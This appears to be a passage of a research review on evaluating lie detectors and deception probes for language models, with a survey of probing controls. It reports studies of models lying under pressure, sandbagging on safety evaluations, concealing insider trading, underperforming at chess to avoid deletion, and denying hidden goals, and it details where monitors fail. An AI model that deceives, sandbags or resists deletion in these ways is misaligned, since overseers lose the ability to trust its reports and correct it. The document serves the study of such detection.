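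The same words appear under both instructions, so the probe can't separate them by wording. But the instruction always matches the label, so a high score on this data could just mean that the probe detects an instruction to be deceptive. The transfer tests are much more informative. In one, a model in a simulated trading job hides its insider trading, though nobody tells it to deceive. In others, the model plays characters who have a reason to lie, or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. The AUROCs were between 0.96 and 0.999, and the probe reportedly caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses at the 1% threshold. The result on the trading test means the probe can't have been detecting only the instruction.

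#### A correction to the detection rate

When Cooney and colleagues tried to replicate these results, they could reach the published detection rate only by copying what seems to be an error in the released code. The threshold should be the score that only 1% of ordinary responses exceed, but the code used the score that 1% of all the individual tokens in those responses exceed. After they corrected this, the share of lies caught in the role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%.

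Pooling tokens can set the threshold too low. Suppose 97 ordinary responses have 200 tokens each, all with low scores, and three have ten tokens each, all with high scores. Only 30 of the 19,430 tokens, or about 0.15%, have high scores, so the threshold ends up among the low scores. The detector then flags all three short responses, for a false positive rate of at least 3%. The original threshold here must also have been too low, though not necessarily because of short responses. Correcting it reduced the number of lies caught, so it must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary responses.

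The AUROCs aren't affected because they don't depend on the threshold. The probe still ranks lies above honest responses about as well as its developers reported, but it catches fewer lies at the stated false positive rate.

That false positive rate also applies only to ordinary chat. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, told to protect the company's reputation even by leaving things out. When an airline executive asked whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes, the model answered truthfully, but a probe trained with the same instructions flagged the answer as deceptive. People would mostly want a lie detector for situations like this, where the model has a reason to lie.

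### Other kinds of lies

Liars' Bench, a benchmark by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025), covers a wider range of lies. Some come from models under pressure, such as a model that gives a wrong answer when a question seems to have a harmful purpose. Others come from models trained to lie, such as one that assumes the user is a man but denies knowing the user's gender. According to Cooney and colleagues, the unrelated-questions classifier and the deception probe both had a balanced accuracy close to chance in many of these settings. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest responses it doesn't flag, so guessing scores 0.5.

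A detector that fails at its old threshold may still rank lies above honest responses, as with the sandbagging probes that Lin and colleagues tested. Cooney and colleagues found this in models they had trained to hide a behavior. The same kind of probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.52 but an AUROC of 0.75, so its ranking partly transferred even though its threshold didn't.

#### Fine-tuned detectors

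One suspected cause of these failures was that many detectors learn from lies that someone else wrote for the model. *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026) therefore used lies that models produced themselves. Its dataset has about 200,000 labeled examples from eight model families in 12 settings. In one setting, a chess model learns that its developers will delete it if it plays too well, and then chooses a bad move. In another, the model picks a wrong exam answer marked with a star, then justifies it without mentioning the star.

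To label the examples, they asked the model each question neutrally and then again under pressure. If the answers conflicted, they treated the second as a possible lie. GPT-5's review of these candidates then changed about 25% of the labels.

Gemma-3 models trained to answer, with a single letter, whether they had lied improved from an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lies used in training. On types not used in training, the AUROC was only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training. Combining more datasets didn't help, and most of the improvement came in the first 400 examples.

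The pattern of transfer is more informative than the average. A detector trained on models that falsely claimed they could not do a task with ASCII text also worked on the chess lies, in which the model pretends to play badly. Detectors of sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user against the model's own stated belief, worked fairly well on other forms of sycophancy. But detectors trained on factual lies failed on role-play, and detectors trained on other lies almost never caught sandbagging. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that transfer depended on surface similarity rather than an underlying intent to deceive.

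This fits the idea that the detectors used shortcuts, but lies that look alike are often also the same kind of lie. Pretending to be bad at chess and pretending to be unable to do a text task are both ways of hiding an ability. A detector that had learned to recognise only hidden ability would show the same pattern. Hopkins and colleagues also point out that some of the labeled lies may not be lies. For example, a model may have no information about the star's influence on its answer, in which case it isn't hiding anything.

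The larger Qwen3-235B did much better without any training. When Hopkins and colleagues simply asked it whether the assistant had lied, its AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99. Two things could explain this score even if the model had not found something common to all these lies that the smaller models missed. In most of the published examples, the lying version contains a visible reason to lie, such as a threat or a star, that the truthful version lacks, so a capable model could score well by noticing the pressure. One version of the prompt left out the system message, which removed many of the threats but not the star. The labels also depended on GPT-5's judgement, so the score partly measures how often two large models agree about what counts as a lie.

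### One trait or several

A detector trained to find pneumonia in X-rays would fail on skin infections even if it had learned only real signs of pneumonia. The label "infection" covers both, but they don't look alike. "Deception" could also cover things that don't look alike, in which case a detector's failure to transfer would not be evidence that it had learned a shortcut.

If so, it would make sense to build a separate detector for each type of deception. Natarajan and colleagues tried this with the Goldowsky-Dill recipe on a smaller model, Gemma-2-9B. They first trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and ways of choosing tokens. The choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts 2.5%. They interpret this as evidence that the probes detect an intent to deceive rather than particular content. The results suggest that the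 subject of the facts matters little, but a probe's performance would also depend heavily on the instructions if it only recognised the role they describe. The percentages also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor.

They then wrote 16 pairs of instructions, each for a different type of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or white lies. For each dataset, the table compares the default probe with the specialised probe that did best.

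| Test data | Default probe (AUROC) | Best specialised probe (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Repeating the denial when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing someone of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Average of all ten datasets | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The improvement from 0.689 to 0.797 is partly a selection effect, because Natarajan and colleagues picked the best probe for each dataset after seeing every probe's results on it. They call 0.797 a ceiling. When they had to choose one probe in advance for all ten datasets, the average was 0.721.

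The probe that did best on half of a dataset was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance, so the choice of probe wasn't pure luck. But someone who wants to catch an unfamiliar kind of lie has no labeled examples for choosing a probe. A more realistic test used new scenarios written for each type of deception, with the probe chosen by type alone. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases and ranked in the top three in eight, compared with about three expected by chance.

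This is decent evidence that lies differ in ways that matter to a probe, though probably in fewer than 16 ways, since the scores of six of the probes, including those for white lies, exaggeration and forgery, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.85. The approach also doesn't reliably help other models. Cooney and colleagues trained probes on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied data for 31 models and tested them on trivia questions that the models had answered honestly or falsely under a wide range of prompts. The median balanced accuracy was 0.81, compared with 0.84 for probes trained on the original data. Accuracy rose from 0.84 to 0.92 for one Qwen model but fell from 0.95 to 0.82 for a closely related one.

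#### Removing the surface features

Another way to repair a detector is to assume it learned a shortcut and try to remove that shortcut. If the detector then works better on data it was not built from, the shortcut was at least part of the problem.

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes for Gemma 3 models had AUROCs of at least 0.998 on clean data, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. After training on text in several styles, the probes had average AUROCs of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles absent from the training data. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect the lies in these styles, but the narrow training data had allowed the original probes to rely on style.

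Transfer between subject areas was still poor. The paper attributes this to how the models represent deception, because a probe limited to a single direction in the activations reached only 0.61 to 0.80, while probes that used five or more directions recovered the signal. Both explanations may therefore be right about the same probes. The probes may use style as a shortcut, and the models may also represent deception differently from one subject area to another.

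*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* describes a way to remove surface features without collecting new data. It starts by splitting the activations of Llama-3.1-8B into principal components, the directions along which they vary most. Another language model reads the examples with the highest and lowest values on each component and judges whether the contrast looks like deception in general or something specific to the training data. The researchers then train a probe on only the most promising components. They measure success as the share of the gap that this closes between an ordinary probe and an ideal one:

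gap closed = (selected − ordinary) / (ideal − ordinary)

The method closed 78% of the gap on reports about insider trading, but only 25% on sandbagging. Ordinary probes relied heavily on components that seemed to describe surface features of the training data. Transfer improved when the probe had fewer of these features to use, even though the training examples and labels stayed the same, which supports the shortcut explanation. But the method can only keep components that look like deception to the language model judging them, so it may discard real signs of lying that are hard to describe in words.

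### When a detector does transfer

In *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, Luikham (2026) tested transfer in both directions with Llama-3.1-70B. In half of the data, the model lied because the prompt told it to. In the other half, the prompt only gave it an incentive to lie, and another model judged whether it had. The table shows the AUROCs.

| Trained on | Tested on instructed lies | Tested on spontaneous lies |
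|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.000 | 0.918 |
| Spontaneous lies | 0.999 | 0.981 |

Luikham suggests that spontaneous lies leave subtler traces, and that a probe that can find them can also find the obvious ones. A simpler explanation is that the instructed data contain a confound. Every lie in them follows an instruction to lie, so a probe trained on them can partly rely on the instruction, which doesn't help with spontaneous lies. A probe trained on spontaneous lies has no such instruction to rely on and must use something else. The 0.999 is therefore better evidence than the 1.000, although slightly lower.

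The 0.918 probably overstates how well the probes trained on instructed lies transfer, because it is the best result from several combinations of token positions. When Luikham trained classifiers on instructed data to distinguish made-up answers, omissions and honest answers, the classifiers identified only 16% of the spontaneous made-up answers and 39% of the omissions. They identified over 99% of the honest answers, so they seem to have labeled most answers honest.

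The two datasets also share features that could explain the successful transfer. GPT-5 mini wrote all the scenarios, and in each one the prompt states a fact and the user asks about it. A probe that detected a mismatch between the answer and the stated fact would transfer almost perfectly from one dataset to the other. It would also flag a model that had misread the prompt, and it might miss a lie about something the prompt doesn't mention.

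#### Lies that the text doesn't reveal

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tested whether probes can get past this limit. They trained probes on 152,980 transcripts from 28 groups of datasets, in which nearly every lie contradicts something stated earlier or a well-known fact. They balanced the labels and controlled for transcript length and number of messages. They then tested the probes on eight models trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, seven of them from Cooney and colleagues. Each model falsely denied having its own goal and truthfully denied having other goals, and nothing in the visible text shows which denials are lies.

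The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two, and 0.63 for the last. This is far better than chance, and a probe that only compared an answer with facts in the text couldn't have done it. But with thresholds set for a 2% false positive rate, the probe caught a median of only 40% of the lies. The researchers did about as well without a probe by asking each model whether it had responded truthfully and comparing the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. This method had a median AUROC of 0.91, the same as the probe's, and caught 39% of the lies.

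Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested whether variety in the training data caused the transfer, using agents that secretly worked on a second task. More transcripts improved the probes, but spreading the same number of transcripts over more groups made little difference. With about 39,000 transcripts, the number of groups changed the average AUROC by at most 0.005. This is surprising if narrow training data are the main reason probes fail. However, in 19 of the 28 groups, someone asks the model a follow-up question about an earlier answer, so the data may be less varied than you would expect from the number of groups.

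The hidden-goal test also has a possible confound. All the lies are about the model's own goal and all the honest denials are about other goals, so a probe could score well by recognising a topic from the model's training. The way Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the eighth model helps to check this. It steers users towards a fictional company that rents out computer chips, but only if a line in its prompt says that the user is a business customer. For users on the free plan it has no such goal, so the same denial is true.

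For business customers, the probe separated false denials from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997 and flagged 94% of the false ones. For free users, it flagged only 2% of the denials about the same goal, so it must respond to more than the topic. But the AUROC for free users was still 0.745, and a probe that detected only lying should have scored about 0.5. Either the topic raises the probe's score somewhat even when the model is telling the truth, or the model's hidden goal is still partly present when it talks to free users.

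## Checking what the probe itself has learned

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their deception probes on 152,980 transcripts. A probe can learn a lot from that many examples, so its accuracy may come more from its own training than from what the network represents. Researchers who study how language models represent grammar ran into this problem years earlier and developed most of the controls for it.

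### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, examined probes that read a word's part of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. The activations for a word usually reveal which word it is. A probe can therefore memorise that "dog" is a noun, and label most new sentences correctly even if the network represents nothing about parts of speech. To measure how well a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang built a control task that it can solve in no other way:

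1. For each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, draw one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence. "Dog" might be an adverb throughout.
3. Train a probe of the same design on these labels, using the same activations.
4. Test both probes on new sentences and subtract:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

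A word keeps its random tag in every sentence, so a probe that memorises the tags can apply them to new sentences. Wu and Zhang gave each face its own random label, so memorising the labels could not help with new faces.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Multi-layer, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Multi-layer, far fewer hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

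The large multi-layer probe is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe, and it can learn arbitrary tags nearly as well as real ones. Its higher accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it found something in ELMo that the linear probe missed. Dropout, a standard precaution that switches off random parts of the probe during training, didn't make the large probe worse at learning arbitrary tags, but shrinking its hidden layer did, with almost no loss of accuracy on real tags.

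A selectivity of 4.5 doesn't mean that only 4.5 points of the accuracy come from ELMo. The two accuracies belong to separately trained probes, and a probe that could have memorised the real tags may not have done so. Partial-input baselines have the same weakness, because they measure what a model could have done with a cue. Hewitt and Liang did find a suspicious pattern of errors in the large probe, which often mistook singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in a company name, for plurals, perhaps because it was combining cues by itself.

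The control is most useful when it completely invalidates a result. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), a probe on one Llama model had the correct answer to a task about object colours among its ten best guesses 82.4% of the time. With control labels, the figure was 88.2%. There were only about eight colours, so a probe could do well by always listing the common ones. The control probe matched or beat the real one in all six models, so without it the paper would have reported six false findings.

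### The information-theoretic reply

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a probe either reads structure from the network or learns the task. They define the aim of probing as estimating how much the representation R reduces uncertainty about the tag T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag, in bits, before seeing the representation, and H(T | R) is what remains afterwards. Nobody can calculate the remainder directly, but a probe's average prediction error, also in bits, can't be smaller. Every probe q therefore gives a lower bound:

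I(T; R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T | R)

A weak probe underestimates the true value, and a more accurate one brings the bound closer to it. On this account, researchers should use the most accurate probe they can train, even if its selectivity is low.

Pimentel and colleagues also think the control task is a bad comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best solution to the control task is therefore a lookup table, so choosing probes for their selectivity means choosing ones that memorise badly. They don't see why that is desirable, since learning a language involves a lot of memorising.

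They prefer to keep the real task and remove information from the input. Their "gain" is the information in the full representation minus the information left after a control function removes the context. For English, the uncertainty about a tag was 3.61 bits. A probe on BERT, another early language model, reduced this to 0.23 bits, and one on fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence, reduced it to 0.39. The gain from context was 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the original uncertainty. In six of the eleven languages they studied, the estimated gain was slightly negative. That is impossible in theory, so even their best probes were missing information.

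They prove that BERT's activations contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does. Two different sentences almost never produce exactly the same activations, so in principle one can recover the sentence from the activations. A perfect probe would therefore measure a fact about English rather than about BERT.

The proof seems to me to support Hewitt and Liang's worry more than it undermines it.

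A powerful enough deception probe could reconstruct the transcript from the activations and classify it from the text alone, as a reader would. It might be a good lie detector, but its accuracy would not be evidence that the network represents its own deception. The important measure is how easily a probe can extract the property, but Pimentel and colleagues accept that their account does not define ease of extraction.

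### Description length

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, offer a way to measure ease of extraction. Alice has the activations and the labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. In their "online" version, Alice sends the first block of labels without any help from a probe. Both then train the same probe on that block, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next one. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. The total length is

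L = t₁ log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(yᵢ₊₁ | xᵢ₊₁)

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block, K is the number of possible labels, and pᵢ is the probability that the probe trained on the first i blocks gives to the correct labels y of the next block, given its activations x.

Suppose Alice sends 100 yes/no labels in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits. If the property is easy to read, a probe trained on those 10 examples might give each correct label a probability of 0.9, which takes 0.15 bits per label, or 4.6 bits for the second block. After 40 examples the probability might be 0.95, so the last block takes 4.4 bits and the total is 19. If the property is hard to read, the probe might still be at chance after 10 examples, so the second block takes the full 30 bits. Even if the probe reaches 0.95 after 40 examples, the total is 44 bits. The final probes are equally good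 in both cases, but the higher total shows that the second property was much harder to learn.

Description length separated real tags from random ones where accuracy failed. On ELMo's word embeddings, the layer that ignores context, a multi-layer probe scored 93.7% on real tags and 96.3% on random ones, so its selectivity was negative. But the description length was 173 kilobits for the real tags and 302 for the random ones. One layer up, the figures were 96 and 515. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on the embeddings. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

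They also tested a version that directly penalizes the probe's weights and prunes unneeded units. On ELMo's first contextual layer, the pruned probe kept 55 and 35 units in its two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

Part of this difference comes from the labels rather than the network. Real tags follow patterns that random tags lack, so they should be easier to learn from almost any representation that preserves those patterns. Comparing different networks on the same labels avoids this problem.

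### Untrained networks

Researchers usually check what the probe itself has learned by training the same probe on a network with the same design but random weights. If the probe does equally well on both networks, its accuracy is no evidence that the original network learned anything relevant in training.

Probes can score highly even on a randomised network. Voita and Titov randomised every ELMo layer above the word embeddings, and probes still identified parts of speech with 95.7% accuracy, compared with 97.8% for the trained network. Description length showed a clearer gap, with 294 kilobits for the randomised network and 192 for the trained one. However, the randomised network kept its trained word embeddings, and random layers don't necessarily destroy the information in them.

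When Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) reset all the weights of GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*, a multi-layer probe's accuracy fell from 94.0% to 47.9%. The experiments differ in other ways, but a study that reports an "untrained baseline" should specify which weights were random, because randomising only the upper layers tests what those layers add, while randomising all the weights tests the effect of training as a whole.

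Li and colleagues also tried replacing the probe with a trainable prefix, a set of vectors placed before the sentence that steers GPT-2 into producing the tag itself. They ran the control task on both the trained and the untrained network:

| Method | Real tags, trained | Random tags, trained | Selectivity, trained | Random tags, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix | 94.3% | 74.5% | 19.8 | 7.7% |
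| Multi-layer probe | 94.0% | 69.6% | 24.4 | 45.7% |
| Linear probe | 89.6% | 48.8% | 40.8 | 35.8% |

The prefix has the worst selectivity of the three methods, but it learned almost nothing on the untrained network, which suggests that it does the least learning by itself. These results conflict because accuracy on a control task also depends on the representation. To memorise a tag for each word, a method has to tell the words apart, which is easier with a trained network. A network that represents word identity very clearly can therefore lower a probe's selectivity, even if it also represents grammar well.

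*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) reports negative selectivity on two tasks about sentence structure for this reason. On its tasks about short word sequences, selectivity was instead higher than the real probe's own score. The test sequences never appeared in training, so the control probe had nothing useful to memorise and its R² fell below zero. Subtracting that negative score raised the selectivity. Selectivity figures from different tasks or networks are therefore hard to compare.

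### Confounds that the network represents

All these controls test whether the probe learns too much by itself. They don't detect when a probe accurately reads a confound from the network instead of the trait.

Suppose a researcher trains a deception probe on 1,000 responses, in which all the lies answer multiple-choice questions and all the honest responses answer open ones. The network clearly represents the question format, so a linear probe that reads only the format might be right 99% of the time. The same kind of probe trained on random labels would be right about 50% of the time on new responses. The selectivity, which is the difference between these two accuracies, would be 49 points, nearly the maximum, even though the first probe detects nothing about deception.

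This probe would also have a short description length, because it needs very few examples to learn the format. Training the same probe on an untrained network might expose the problem if the format were just as easy to read there, but this test would miss a confound that the network learned to represent in training.

A detector that responds to the confound can have higher selectivity than one that responds to the trait. In the example of the 1,000 people, if both detectors' accuracy falls to 50% with random labels, A's selectivity is 45 points and B's is 25, although only B responds to the trait.

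Devbunova's usual probe for evaluation awareness is an example of this, because it tracked the format of the prompt. She didn't run a control task, but a linear probe that separates its training categories as cleanly as hers did would almost certainly have passed one. Barez and colleagues have good reason to recommend control tasks and untrained baselines, but they go too far when they write that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". High selectivity indicates only that the representation encodes something that correlates with the label.

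#### Aiming the control at a particular cue

A researcher who suspects a particular confound can build it into the control. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well using position alone. One control shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, which preserves the success rate at each position but breaks any other link between activations and labels. All 50 probes beat this control, with an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other, so they must use more than position.

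*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) applies the same idea to probes for detecting whether a model saw a benchmark's questions in training. Such a probe compares suspect questions with questions the model supposedly never saw, and it will use any difference between the two sets, including topic and style. Braun therefore calls for a control that includes both random labels and the strongest classifier someone can build from the surface differences between the sets.

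Subtracting a control also adds the control's error to the result. The p-value of Braun's one significant finding rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745 when Braun allowed for uncertainty in the correction instead of treating it as exact.

### Prompts as a sample

Many probes for deception and evaluation awareness depend on a pair of contrasting prompts, and researchers often choose just one pair. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested how much that choice matters. Noël wrote six prompts telling the model that it is being evaluated and six telling it that it is in ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs. Both prompts in a pair contained identical task text. For each pair, the probe direction was the difference between the model's average activations under the two prompts.

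Noël then scored each direction on 400 other items, half-way between a test of the probe and a test of the model,

 since earlier studies had reported such scores as facts about the model. The items came labeled as tests or ordinary use, and the score is how far the AUROC at the best layer lies from 0.5. The table shows the scores of four Qwen2.5 models for three pairs. All three use the same evaluation prompt, about a monitored trial, and differ only in the prompt for ordinary use.

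| Prompt for ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent midway through a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using the agent prompt would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one using the chat prompt would conclude the opposite. Across all 36 pairs, the correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive in 21 pairs and negative in 15. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) and Manek (2026) published opposite trends, and both of their correlations fall within this range.

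A correlation across only four models can easily be extreme, but the trend for a given pair was largely the same on separate halves of the 400 items, so noise in the items doesn't explain the differences. The correlation was also sometimes positive and sometimes negative when Noël repeated the experiment with six Qwen3 models and four OLMo-2 models.

The directions also differed between prompt pairs, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.37, where 1 means the same direction. Two directions built from the same pair but different task texts were almost identical, with a similarity of 0.9995. Each pair may bring its own confounds, which would explain the difference. For example, the contrast between a monitored trial and a private chat also involves privacy and small talk, and the probe direction includes all of these.

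#### How many prompts a comparison needs

A researcher who tests one prompt pair on thousands of items has a large sample of items but a sample of one prompt. Noël therefore treats prompts as a source of sampling error, like the people in a survey, and estimates how reliably a study can rank models:

reliability = σ²_m / (σ²_m + σ²_mw/k + σ²_mi/n + σ²_res/(kn))

Here σ²_m is the variance between models, σ²_mw is the variance from models responding differently to different prompt pairs, σ²_mi is the same for sets of items, and σ²_res is the remaining variance. The study uses k prompt pairs and n sets of items. Adding sets of items shrinks only the terms divided by n, so it doesn't reduce the error from the prompts.

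Differences between the four Qwen2.5 models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in scores. With one prompt pair and one set of items, reliability was 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlimited items would raise it only to 0.021, while unlimited prompt pairs would raise it to 0.541. Noël estimates that a study would need about nine prompt pairs to reach the conventional standard of 0.80, assuming the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

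These figures are rough because they rest on four models from one family. If those models are about equally aware of being tested, the variance between them will be small even with a perfect probe. The reliability estimates also varied widely in the other two families. But the case for using several prompts doesn't depend on the exact number, and other experiments support it. When Natarajan and colleagues repeated their analysis of deception probes on Llama-3.3-70B, the choice of instructions explained 71.0% of the variation in performance, almost the same as on the smaller Gemma model.

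The two Llama probes that Jayabahu compared on rival conversations came from a larger test with 14 system prompts. Probes fitted separately for each prompt had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe fitted on the reference prompt scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on the same 14. Most of the apparent difference between prompts therefore came from refitting the probe. But this result rests on one reference prompt, and another might have produced a worse probe.

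Using more prompts makes a score more reproducible, but it doesn't remove a confound from the test data. In Noël's 400 items, the tests were mostly synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the other items were real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, helped by words such as "choices" and "write".

Noël adapted the control task to Manek's published probes to see how high a meaningless direction could score on such data. Manek had built each direction by averaging the differences between paired activations, so Noël randomly reversed some of the differences before averaging. This keeps the method and the data but removes the contrast that gives the direction its meaning. The resulting directions scored between 70% and 116% of the published values. One of the four models clearly beat this control with one prompt format and two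 others did with another, but none did with both.

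## Intervening on the model's internal representation

A probe that passes every control in the last section shows that a network's activations contain some information, but the network may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, demonstrated this by training networks on a task for which one piece of information was useless.

### Information that a network encodes but doesn't need

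Ravichander and colleagues took MultiNLI, a standard dataset for natural language inference, and kept only the 69,652 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because the tense never varied, it could not help a network trained on these pairs judge whether one sentence followed from the other. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They then trained probes to tell past from present tense.

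A probe identified tense with 82.8% accuracy in one typical network trained only on the past tense, and with 82.9% accuracy when the network was trained on mixed tenses. Guessing would give 50%. The network trained only on the past tense had no use for tense, so the 82.9% does not show that the network trained on mixed tenses uses tense to judge inferences. The results were similar when the probe identified whether a sentence's subject or object was singular.

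Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, probe accuracy fell to about 63% for both kinds of training data, which is still above chance. Sorting errors could explain some of this remaining accuracy, since the automatic labels for tense agreed with existing ones only 89% of the time. But the researchers found the same thing in an artificial task that avoids this problem, in which networks compared the first letters of two strings. Half the strings had a "c" inserted at random, and probes could detect it well above chance even though it was irrelevant to the answer.

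Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a failed probe can be more informative than a successful one, because a network can hardly use information it doesn't have. But a poor probe can miss information that the network does have. One of Jayabahu's probes failed to recover the truth from the same activations that let another recover it perfectly.

### Removing a direction

A more direct test is to remove the property from the activations and see what the network can no longer do. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT, which predicts words:

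1. Train a linear probe to read a property, such as part of speech, from the activations.
2. Remove the direction that the probe uses from every activation.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does noticeably better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Pass the altered activations to the rest of the network and measure how well it still predicts words.

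*Steering the Language Axis* (2026), a paper on the direction that controls which language a model writes in, gives a formula for removing a single direction:

h′ = h − ((h − μ) · d) d

Here h is the activation, μ is the average activation, and d is the direction, scaled to length 1. The product (h − μ) · d is how far the activation lies from the average along d, and the formula subtracts that much along d. Afterwards all activations have the same value along d, so a probe that reads only d gives every input the same score. Components at right angles to d don't change.

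Elazar and colleagues first tested BERT on words that it could see in the input. It got 94% of them right before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Words right after removal | Words right after removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical role | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
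| Named entities | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The last column is essential because BERT's activations have only 768 dimensions, and deleting hundreds of them harms the model regardless of what they encode. Removing the directions that encode the 12 part-of-speech tags lowered accuracy far more than removing equally many random directions, which suggests that BERT uses something in the part-of-speech directions. Removing the directions that encode where phrases start did not lower accuracy, although a probe could identify phrase starts far more accurately than the 59% it would get by always giving the most common label.

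BERT may still use phrase boundaries before its last layer, where these results were measured. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words and removed information about phrase boundaries from middle layers, BERT's predictions got slightly worse than when they removed information at random.

The evidence on grammatical roles is weaker than the paper suggests. Removing 738 random directions damaged BERT's predictions almost as much as removing the directions the probes had found. When BERT had to guess hidden words, accuracy was 4.7% in both cases. By the paper's own rule, this result is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical roles, yet the paper lists them among the properties important for predicting words.

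The random control also matches only the number of directions removed. If activations vary more along a probe's directions than along random ones, removing the probe's directions changes the activations more. *Steering the Language Axis* avoids this by scaling its random vectors to change the activation by exactly as much as the real intervention does.

#### What removal misses

The method removes only the information a linear probe can detect, and later layers may recover the property from what remains. After Elazar and colleagues removed information about 12 part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on later layers were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. If removal has no effect, the network may have rebuilt the property.

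#### What removal takes with it

Removing a concept can also remove features that are only correlated with it, because the probe used to find the concept may rely on them. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the concept's own features would give the probe perfect accuracy. Their proof assumes that training looks for the boundary with the widest gap between two classes. Using a correlated feature widens that gap if the feature also separates the examples nearest the boundary.

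Suppose an activation has two coordinates, p for profession and g for gender, and a classifier judges profession from the sign of p alone. A probe that captured only gender would have the direction (0, 1), and removing that direction would leave p unchanged. But if gender and profession are correlated in the training data, the probe's direction might tilt to (0.6, 0.8). If the average activation is zero, removing this direction turns p into 0.64p − 0.48g, so the classifier now depends on gender, which it previously ignored. For someone with p = 1, the new value is −0.32 if g = 2, which flips the classifier's answer, and 1.6 if g = −2, which doesn't.

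Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers they had trained to ignore a concept. One classifier judged whether sentences contradicted each other. Its training examples were all alike in their use of words such as "no" and "nobody", so removing information about negation should not have affected it. But its accuracy eventually fell to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for removal. A researcher using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used negation.

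Elazar and colleagues' random control would not catch this mistake, because random directions have no particular connection to contradiction. Another of their controls might, in which they gave the network the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its last step. This fully restored accuracy for the 12 part-of-speech tags but raised it to only 73.8% for grammatical roles, so the removal had also removed other information. In Kumar and colleagues' case, labels for negation should likewise restore only part of the lost accuracy.

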